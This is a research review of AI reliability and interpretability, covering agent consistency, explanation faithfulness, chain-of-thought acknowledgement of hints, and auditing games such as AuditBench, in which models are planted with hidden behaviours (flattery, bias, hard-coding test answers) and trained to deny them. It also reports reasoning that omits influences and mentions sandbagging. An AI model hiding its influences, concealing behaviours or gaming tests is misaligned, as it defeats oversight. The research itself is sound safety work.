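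A stricter rule is to release an answer only when all three runs agree. The variable agent then releases 73 per cent of its answers, and 99.9 per cent of those are right. The fixed agent still releases all of its answers, including the wrong ones. Agreement among runs is therefore weak evidence of correctness when an agent's errors are consistent. Real agents make both variable and consistent errors, and GPT-5's results suggest that voting could not correct about a third of its errors on tasks near the limit of its ability.

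Retrying works only as well as the check used to decide when to stop. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer is correct with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91 per cent. For a harder task with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, the probability falls to 53 per cent. More attempts do not help, because they give the agent more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

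These methods suit tasks that produce an answer before anything irreversible happens. An agent can propose three refunds and issue the one that wins a vote, but it has to hold the vote before issuing any. Someone also has to handle the cases where the system withholds an answer. A system that withholds 12 per cent of its records may be a clear improvement in an office with staff to review them, but in an emergency brake, withholding an answer can itself be a failure.

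### Failures without a known cause

Benchmarks measure reliability, but they do not show why a system is unreliable. For instance, Rabanser and colleagues can show that an agent's success depends on how a customer words a request, but their scores do not show what in the model causes this.

Researchers can investigate some causes of unreliability without looking inside the network. Agents varied between runs even at a temperature of zero, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to sources such as changing loads on shared servers and rounding differences that arise when arithmetic is done in a different order. Running the same model with its arithmetic in a fixed order would test that explanation. If the outcomes stopped varying, developers could make the agent repeatable, though it might then fail the same tasks every time.

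Sensitivity to wording is a more promising subject for interpretability. Researchers could compare a model's internal activity on two wordings of the same request, one where the agent succeeds and one where it fails, and then alter the activity that differs. If this made the agent succeed on new requests with similar wording, they would have evidence of a cause they could try to fix.

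## Experiments on whether explanations of models are accurate and stable

An explanation generally has to be accurate before it can make a system more reliable, because an engineer who relies on the wrong cause may repair something that was working. Nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's output, so researchers can rarely check accuracy directly and use indirect tests instead. To test faithfulness, they change the supposed cause and check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct. To test stability, they make a change that should not matter and check whether the explanation stays the same.

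### Changing the supposed cause

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a faithfulness test. Google's language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, for instance as 2 to 9.

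One possible explanation is that the names "max" and "min" caused Gemma's error. A test supported this, as the error appeared in only one of 30 responses after an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b". Another possible explanation, that the surrounding code was confusing, failed its test because Gemma still got the range wrong about 93 per cent of the time when it was given only the function. The renaming result shows that the names affect the answer, but not how the network processes them.

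Stability is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. If a tool gave "the person's outline" as the reason for every box a pedestrian detector drew, its explanations would be stable but could be wrong every time. A faithful explanation should also change when the model's computation changes.

### Rankings of important inputs

Explanations of models that work on tables of data often rank the columns by their influence on the output. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested the stability of such rankings as part of a study of 25 datasets, on subjects from spam email to breast cancer. Some of the 14 methods they compared take the ranking directly from a simple model, for example from the coefficients of a linear model. Others are post hoc methods, designed either for neural networks or for any model.

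Gan and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test data 100 times, trained the models afresh each time, and compared the resulting rankings. One of their measures is average overlap. For each depth d from 1 to k, it takes the share of the top d columns that two rankings have in common, and then averages these shares:

average overlap = (1/k) × Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| / d.

Suppose one ranking of a loan model's features begins with age, income and debt, and another begins with income, age and savings. The share of features common to both rankings is 0 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2 and 2/3 at depth 3, so the average overlap across the three depths is 0.56.

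The rankings were often unstable, and noticeably less stable than the models' predictions. On one genetic dataset, one method scored over 0.9 and all the others scored below 0.3. The high-scoring method shuffles each column and measures the effect on a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. Different methods also tended to produce different rankings from the same data.

On most datasets, the more accurate methods did not give more stable rankings, and no method was significantly more stable on the datasets where it was more accurate. Simple models were not always more stable than complicated ones, which weakens one possible argument for readable models.

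The rankings could have been faithful even though they changed between splits, because each split produced a new model. If two columns carry almost the same information, one model may rely on the first and the next model on the second, so an accurate ranking would differ between them. Similarly, the coefficients of a linear model describe that model exactly, yet they can change considerably with the training data. This instability is a serious problem for a biologist who wants to know which genes matter, but a smaller one for an engineer diagnosing a single fixed model. The engineer still needs a new explanation after every retraining, even if accuracy has not changed.

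### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Language models are harder to explain because their internal activity has no labels. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, the list has 768 numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network whose parts are easier to label.

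A sparse autoencoder first converts the list h into a much longer list of features, 24,576 of them in one autoencoder for GPT-2. An activation function φ then sets most of the features to zero. Finally, the autoencoder uses the remaining features to reconstruct the original list:

SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

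A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input. It therefore approximates a step in the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the information present at one point in the model. In both cases, people read the labels from a substitute network, so the labels describe the original model only as far as the substitute matches it.

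High-scoring labels are not evidence that an explanation matches the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) cite a finding that labels for sparse autoencoder features score about as well when the underlying model has random weights as when it has been trained. They also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features.

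### What happens when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff tested substitute networks for five models with between 124 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose sentences from Wikipedia text, picked a target word in each, and reworded the text before it at three levels:

- A minor paraphrase replaces one content word with a synonym.
- A medium paraphrase replaces every content word before the target.
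- For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word.

They then compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets share s features, the index is s/(40 − s). The table gives the average index over all layers for two models' sparse autoencoders, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

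| Model | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.18 (6 of 20) | 0.13 (5 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 (18 of 20) | 0.59 (15 of 20) | 0.54 (14 of 20) |

Transcoders were not consistently better or worse. After minor paraphrases, GPT-2's transcoder scored 0.79, well above its autoencoder, while Gemma's scored 0.57, well below.

Ladner and Althoff deliberately made the test severe by choosing target words with many meanings, such as "culture". They also drew a box around the internal activity that the paraphrases produced and searched it for the point with the least overlap. Some points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The figures therefore show how far the features can change, which may be much further than they do for a typical paraphrase.

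This kind of search can find a bad case but cannot rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier, a program that calculates with every point in the box at once to prove an upper limit on the difference between the substitute's output and the original's. The true worst case lies between the largest difference the search finds and this limit. In GPT-2, the differences were substantial in every layer and generally grew in the later ones.

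Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders with a penalty on the whole range of errors it could make within the box. This verification-aware training lowered the proven limit by about 90 per cent. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, although reconstruction of the unaltered sentences became slightly worse. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20.

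Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. When a model's computation changes, a faithful explanation may have to change too. The proven limit is therefore a better test of faithfulness than the overlap, because it compares the substitute with the original on the same input. By that measure, verification-aware training helped considerably, but only for one layer at a time in a model far smaller than those in current products.

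### Whether tools help predict behaviour

An accurate explanation should help people predict what a model will do in a new situation. Karvonen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, tested this in August 2026 with a large collection of experiments like the one on randomNum. Claude Opus 4.6 read models' responses, mostly to real users' requests, flagged unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. Each edit yielded a claim that it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept only claims that were clearly true (the frequency changed by at least 50 points) or clearly false (it changed by at most 15).

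A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- A sparse autoencoder gave the labels of the 15 most active features at each chosen token.
- A natural-language autoencoder described the internal activity at each chosen token in ordinary prose.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to interpret another model's activity, answered questions about a chosen passage.

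The score measures how well these estimates separate true claims from false ones. Given only the conversation, Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how each tool changed the score, including when two other models made the predictions.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | −0.012 | −0.007 | −0.139 |
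| Sparse autoencoder | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.047 |

No tool helped. The changes for Opus 4.8 were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in a separate comparison in the paper they were even closer to zero. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and the result was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

The tools sometimes provided useful information. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change its recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot, and Opus correctly lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25.

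In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect, although it had leaned towards the right answer without the autoencoder.

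The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only three of 479 true claims. Less explicit clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation. This suggests that a tool can be accurate without helping someone who has already read the transcript.

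The result is strong evidence against a general benefit from these three tools, but does not cover every use of interpretability. The predictor could read the model's activity but not alter it, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment. The study also left out methods that trace a computation through the model's weights. Tools like these have helped in audits of models with planted faults, where the fault often shows up as internal activity unrelated to the prompt.

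### Asking the model to explain itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They did not seem to have special access to their own workings, because a different model trained on the same data predicted the effects equally well.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations were specific and confidently worded, but often wrong. They helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse.

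### Written reasoning and hidden influences

Researchers have tested whether the reasoning a language model writes before answering explains its answer, by introducing a known influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options made GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 favour a particular answer. The models never mentioned the order and wrote detailed justifications even when the answer was wrong.

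In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues asked models questions first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, the largest with 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was not clearly higher for larger models.

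These rates are higher than those from 2025, but they are not good evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The choice of judge also makes a large difference. Young used a second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

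| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

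The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the opinion. A model can mention a hint without showing how much the hint affected its answer.

Some of the switches may also have been accidental, since Young ran each question only once with each hint. The sixth hint, which merely moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, about 3 per cent. If chance caused as many switches for the other hints, it would account for up to 29 per cent of the 650 cases in the first row of the table. Chance could not account for most of the missing acknowledgements in that row, and it would matter much less for the hints that caused thousands of switches.

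Users who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from 12 models and found that 55.4 per cent of responses acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning, and 11.8 per cent did not acknowledge it at all.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Agents get information from emails, files and web pages as well as from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions about topics such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They also received evidence of the user's outlook, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails,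 and came either in the user's message or from a tool.

Gema and colleagues checked whether models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor an answer when that answer matched the user's outlook. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the outlook from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

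The study's weak point is that an answer could match the outlook without being influenced by the evidence. Only 43 to 58 per cent of answers matched, depending on the condition, and a model that ignored the evidence but still took a side would match about half the time. Evidence from tools may have influenced fewer answers, which would have left the models with less to disclose.

Another test, which did not depend on whether the reasoning mentioned the influence, compared how well GPT-5.6-Luna detected tailored answers with and without access to the reasoning. Access improved its discrimination score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool. Reading the reasoning of an agent that works mainly through tools would therefore add little to the detection of this kind of influence.

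### When written reasoning affects the answer

Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by altering it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone with five apples buys three more, and researchers change the three to a seven in the model's working. If the model then answers 12, the written step affected the answer. If it answers eight without comment, it bypassed the step. It may also explicitly correct the mistake.

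*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often keep writing after they have reached an answer. Written reasoning is therefore probably more faithful for a long calculation than for a judgement the model could make immediately.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in four of 30 responses.

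Training may make reasoning more candid. In one example from *CRoS* (2026), a model correctly set up the product 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, which is 0.234375, but reported 0.24609375 to match a hint. Models trained with the paper's method more often stated that they were using the hint.

### Which explanations have passed which tests

The tests differ too much for a single ranking, and the most demanding ones cover the smallest models.

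| Explanation | Test | Result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of important columns | Stays the same after retraining | Often failed | Small models for tables |
| Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Match the model when wording changes | Large differences; retraining helped in GPT-2 | 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Three tools that read internal activity | Help predict the effect of an edit | No gain | 8 and 27 billion parameters |
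| Written reasoning | Acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | Passed in 40 to 90% of cases, depending on the model | 7 to 685 billion parameters |
| Causal claims from edited prompts | Hold when another agent repeats the edit | About 90% held | 8 to 397 billion parameters |

The explanations in the last row have the best record. Karvonen and colleagues had a second agent repeat each edit from a written description, which confirmed about 90 per cent of the claims. Each investigation cost only one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model. The claims are about which change to a prompt alters a behaviour. Developers often need to know this, and they can check it without access to the model's internals.

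Editing prompts is less useful when no edit can change only the factor being studied. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, even though it never wrote this down. Anthropic has used interpretability tools on such questions, where there are no known answers to check the findings against. The tools failed to improve predictions where the answers are known, which is a reason to treat their findings on these harder questions as leads for further tests.

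## Experiments on finding and repairing faults with interpretability tools

A tool that does not help people predict a model's behaviour may still help an engineer find a fault. To measure this, researchers can train a flaw into a model, give the model to investigators who do not know what the flaw is, and count how often the investigators find it with each tool. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and the exercise an auditing game.

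Interpretability tools are most fairly compared with good black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, rather than with no tool. For example, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to express scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. An automated investigator that could only chat with the model identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, it succeeded in eight. With a black-box tool that generated many varied prompts, it succeeded in 15.

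False alarms also matter, because an investigator who reports every oddity will find every planted flaw but will also send engineers after many harmless oddities. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) therefore planted three kinds of flaw in the outputs of models trained on real patient data, which have natural irregularities of their own. The auditor, a language model, saw only the predictions. The researchers fixed the rules for judging its reports before the first run, so they could not later count a vague report as a find.

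### Cues that nobody suspected

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in image classifiers. One task was to sort X-rays of hands by age group. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty group, so that a network could learn to identify the group by the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

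To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other groups and counted how often the prediction switched to the group linked with the cue. They called a network faulty if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

They then tested three kinds of post hoc explanation: heat maps, concept scores and influence rankings. Concept scores estimate how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, and influence rankings list the training images that most affected a prediction.

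Heat maps from the faulty network highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. Their similarity to the correct map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Concept scores also revealed the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them. Both types of explanation did poorly at revealing the blur.

An engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where the heat maps have no tag to highlight. For three of the four heat-map methods, the faulty and normal networks' maps of these X-rays were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), but an engineer with only one network cannot make this comparison.

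The heat maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged X-rays to a normal network, the maps tended to highlight the tag even though the network did not rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. A better test is to add the tag to other images and check whether the prediction changes, which does not require access to the network's internals.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

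| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores were better at helping participants confirm a suspected fault than at making them suspect one. Even without a warning, these explanations made participants more hesitant about the faulty classifier, but participants clearly rejected it only when they had both a warning and concept scores.

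### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test on language models in February 2026. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or, when a programming problem cannot be solved, writing code that merely returns the answers needed to pass the tests.

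The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either by having them imitate responses that gave nothing away or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

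The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they used the model's internals. Three were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which translates activity in a middle layer into the words it makes most likely. The other two used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it generates text. One pattern came from comparing honest with dishonest responses, and the other from comparing openings that invite a confession with ordinary ones.

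The best tools were black-box. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran the target model on them and returned the results to the investigator.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Generated prompts; the target continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Generated prompts; the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Generated prompts; the tool supplies the start of the target's answer | 51.6% |
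| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same three sampling techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. Much of the benefit therefore came from generating prompts automatically.

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

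| Behaviour taught with | Training against confessions | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | Penalties | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Penalties | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Averaged over the four groups, the white-box tools changed success by less than half a percentage point. This average is so small largely because steering towards honesty lowered success by 13 points overall. The other four white-box tools must have raised it by about three points on average, still far less than the best black-box tools did.

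Black-box tools also did well partly because of how the behaviours were taught. Prompting the target to continue plain text succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained with documents, probably because the task resembled their training. On models trained with conversations and penalties, no tool, black-box or otherwise, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Another advantage of the black-box tools was that the prompt generators could follow hints from the investigator, while the sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts. A white-box tool that chose its own prompts might do better. Some faults may also be harder to find with black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

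The scoring was lenient for all the tools, because nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. A developer with ten suspicions about a model would have to investigate each one.

### When a tool finds evidence and the investigator misses it

Some tools produced useful evidence that did not lead to a correct guess. In the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features labelled with the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and often missed the cheating. The investigator sometimes misread evidence from black-box tools too. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

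Tools can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and expect it may narrow as agents become more capable. If so, newer agents may be able to do more with the same tools than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. They would presumably also make better use of black-box tools, so the ranking might not change.

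Investigators can also alter the model to expose the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a small part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviours without requiring investigators to know the triggers or search extensively over prompts. Its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

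### How the planting method changes the result

The differences among AuditBench's four groups suggest that a tool's score depends partly on how researchers planted the fault. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks in small models (about a billion parameters): false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

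Detection varied widely. The most realistic method of planting a quirk mixed examples of it into the model's original training on preferred and rejected responses, instead of adding a separate training stage afterwards. Quirks planted this way were often among the hardest to find.

Quirks were harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's responses. An activation oracle led to the right quirk in 16.3 per cent of trials on these models, compared with 41.1 per cent on models that had learned their quirks directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data are stylistically unnatural and leave a trace in the model. A model that learns by imitation is not trained on those data, so it may not acquire the trace.

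These tests were also easier than many real audits because the tools could compare the altered model with the original, which an auditor of a finished product may not have.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) studied how planting a fault in a model damages the rest of it. The researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to give biased answers to medical exam questions. Some chose lower doses for Asian patients, and others were biased by the patient's sex or age. An automated auditor then examined 163 models that showed their bias reliably.

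The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three interpretability tools helped with the race bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find. Without these tools, success correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so some planted faults are easy to find because the model writes them down.

More realistic models were harder to audit in some cases and easier in others. An interpretability tool revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These relationships are correlational, as Wang and colleagues note, but they are still a good reason to check what else the training changed before attributing an audit's success or failure to the tool.

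### Faults that arise naturally

Planted faults often show up as internal activity unrelated to the prompt, and this difference from natural faults may matter more than the training recipe. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can look for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation. The natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied lacked this sign because the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the names in the randomNum code.

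Karvonen and colleagues also reviewed four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain a model's behaviour. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 a description of each behaviour, without its cause, and asked for five likely explanations. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts.

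In these four cases, a language model could have suggested the cause without access to the internals. Someone would still have had to find out which guess was right, and an interpretability tool could help with that. Such a tool could also scan many conversations for behaviour that nobody has noticed. Most auditing games don't measure how useful tools are for either task.

The results so far support using white-box tools alongside good black-box ones, especially when a developer can compare a model with an earlier version. But we can't yet estimate how many natural faults the tools would find. To do that, researchers would need a set of faults that developers had discovered by other means, and would have to give investigators the models as they were before the discovery.

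### Locating a fact and changing it

After finding a fault, an engineer has to remove it without breaking something else. One approach is to locate the part of the network responsible and change it. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on facts stored in language models.

Causal tracing is a method of locating a fact. One example uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle".

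1. The researchers run the model normally and save its internal states. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. They corrupt the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. They run the corrupted input again, but restore the saved state at one word, usually across several neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

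The size of the effect is

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.47, the recovery would be 0.469/0.922, or about 51 per cent. A high recovery means the restored state carries much of the information needed for the answer.

Earlier researchers had used tracing to find large average effects in the early and middle layers, and chose to edit facts there. Their method, ROME, changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing indicates where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, edited each fact at several layers, and compared the recovery at each layer with the success of the edit there.

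The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At the layer that ROME normally edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance in success on average, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent. The results were similar when they measured side effects, such as whether an edit to a fact about Paris also changed the answer for Marseille.

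Locating information in a model and changing the model's output are different problems. A transformer builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what another layer contributes, even if the information is stored in that other layer. Hase and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and leave it for others to test. Their result does not mean that causal tracing is wrong about where the information is.

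Later evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, layers with stronger tracing effects were also better to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a wide range of layers. Two other methods of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so an error in the tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers chose where to edit by testing the edits directly.

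Locating the relevant layers can be more useful when the aim is to remove something selectively. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studied how to make a model that handles images and text forget particular people. It combined causal tracing with two other tests, one of which transplanted weights between models. The layers identified this way proved important for selectively removing the chosen identities using only examples of what the model should forget. This approach fits with Hase and colleagues' finding, because it did not rely on tracing alone to show which weights to change.

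### Repairing image classifiers

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) detected and repaired naturally occurring faults in a network that recognises objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network detected 86.6 per cent of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture, but only 41.2 per cent when nobody was.

They located the fault by hiding the people in photographs that also contained a racket, which changed the network's prediction about the racket 63 per cent of the time. A heat map of one such photograph could have misled an engineer by suggesting that the network was not relying on the person. In 29 of about 2,700 pairs of objects tested this way, hiding one object changed the prediction about the other at least 40 per cent of the time.

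The repair was a targeted form of retraining. Suppose that, out of 200 training images, 90 show both a racket and a person, 90 show neither, 10 show only a racket and 10 show only a person. Plumb and colleagues would add or remove objects to create new images until there were 90 of each kind. The presence of a person would then no longer help predict whether there is a racket. An earlier method that removed objects at random would leave part of the correlation between them.

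The table compares the original networks with the repaired ones. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more objects with fewer false alarms. In the balanced tests, the spurious cue neither helps nor harms.

| Test | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in ordinary COCO photographs | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Objects with spurious cues, balanced | 46.2 | 47.3 |
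| Objects in unusual settings | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Runway or street, ordinary photographs | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| Runway or street, balanced | 48.9 | 83.2 |

The last two rows come from a separate network that had learned to recognise runways by the aeroplanes on them. Repairing it worked much better than repairing the object recogniser. Both repairs slightly lowered performance on ordinary photographs, where the cues had been useful.

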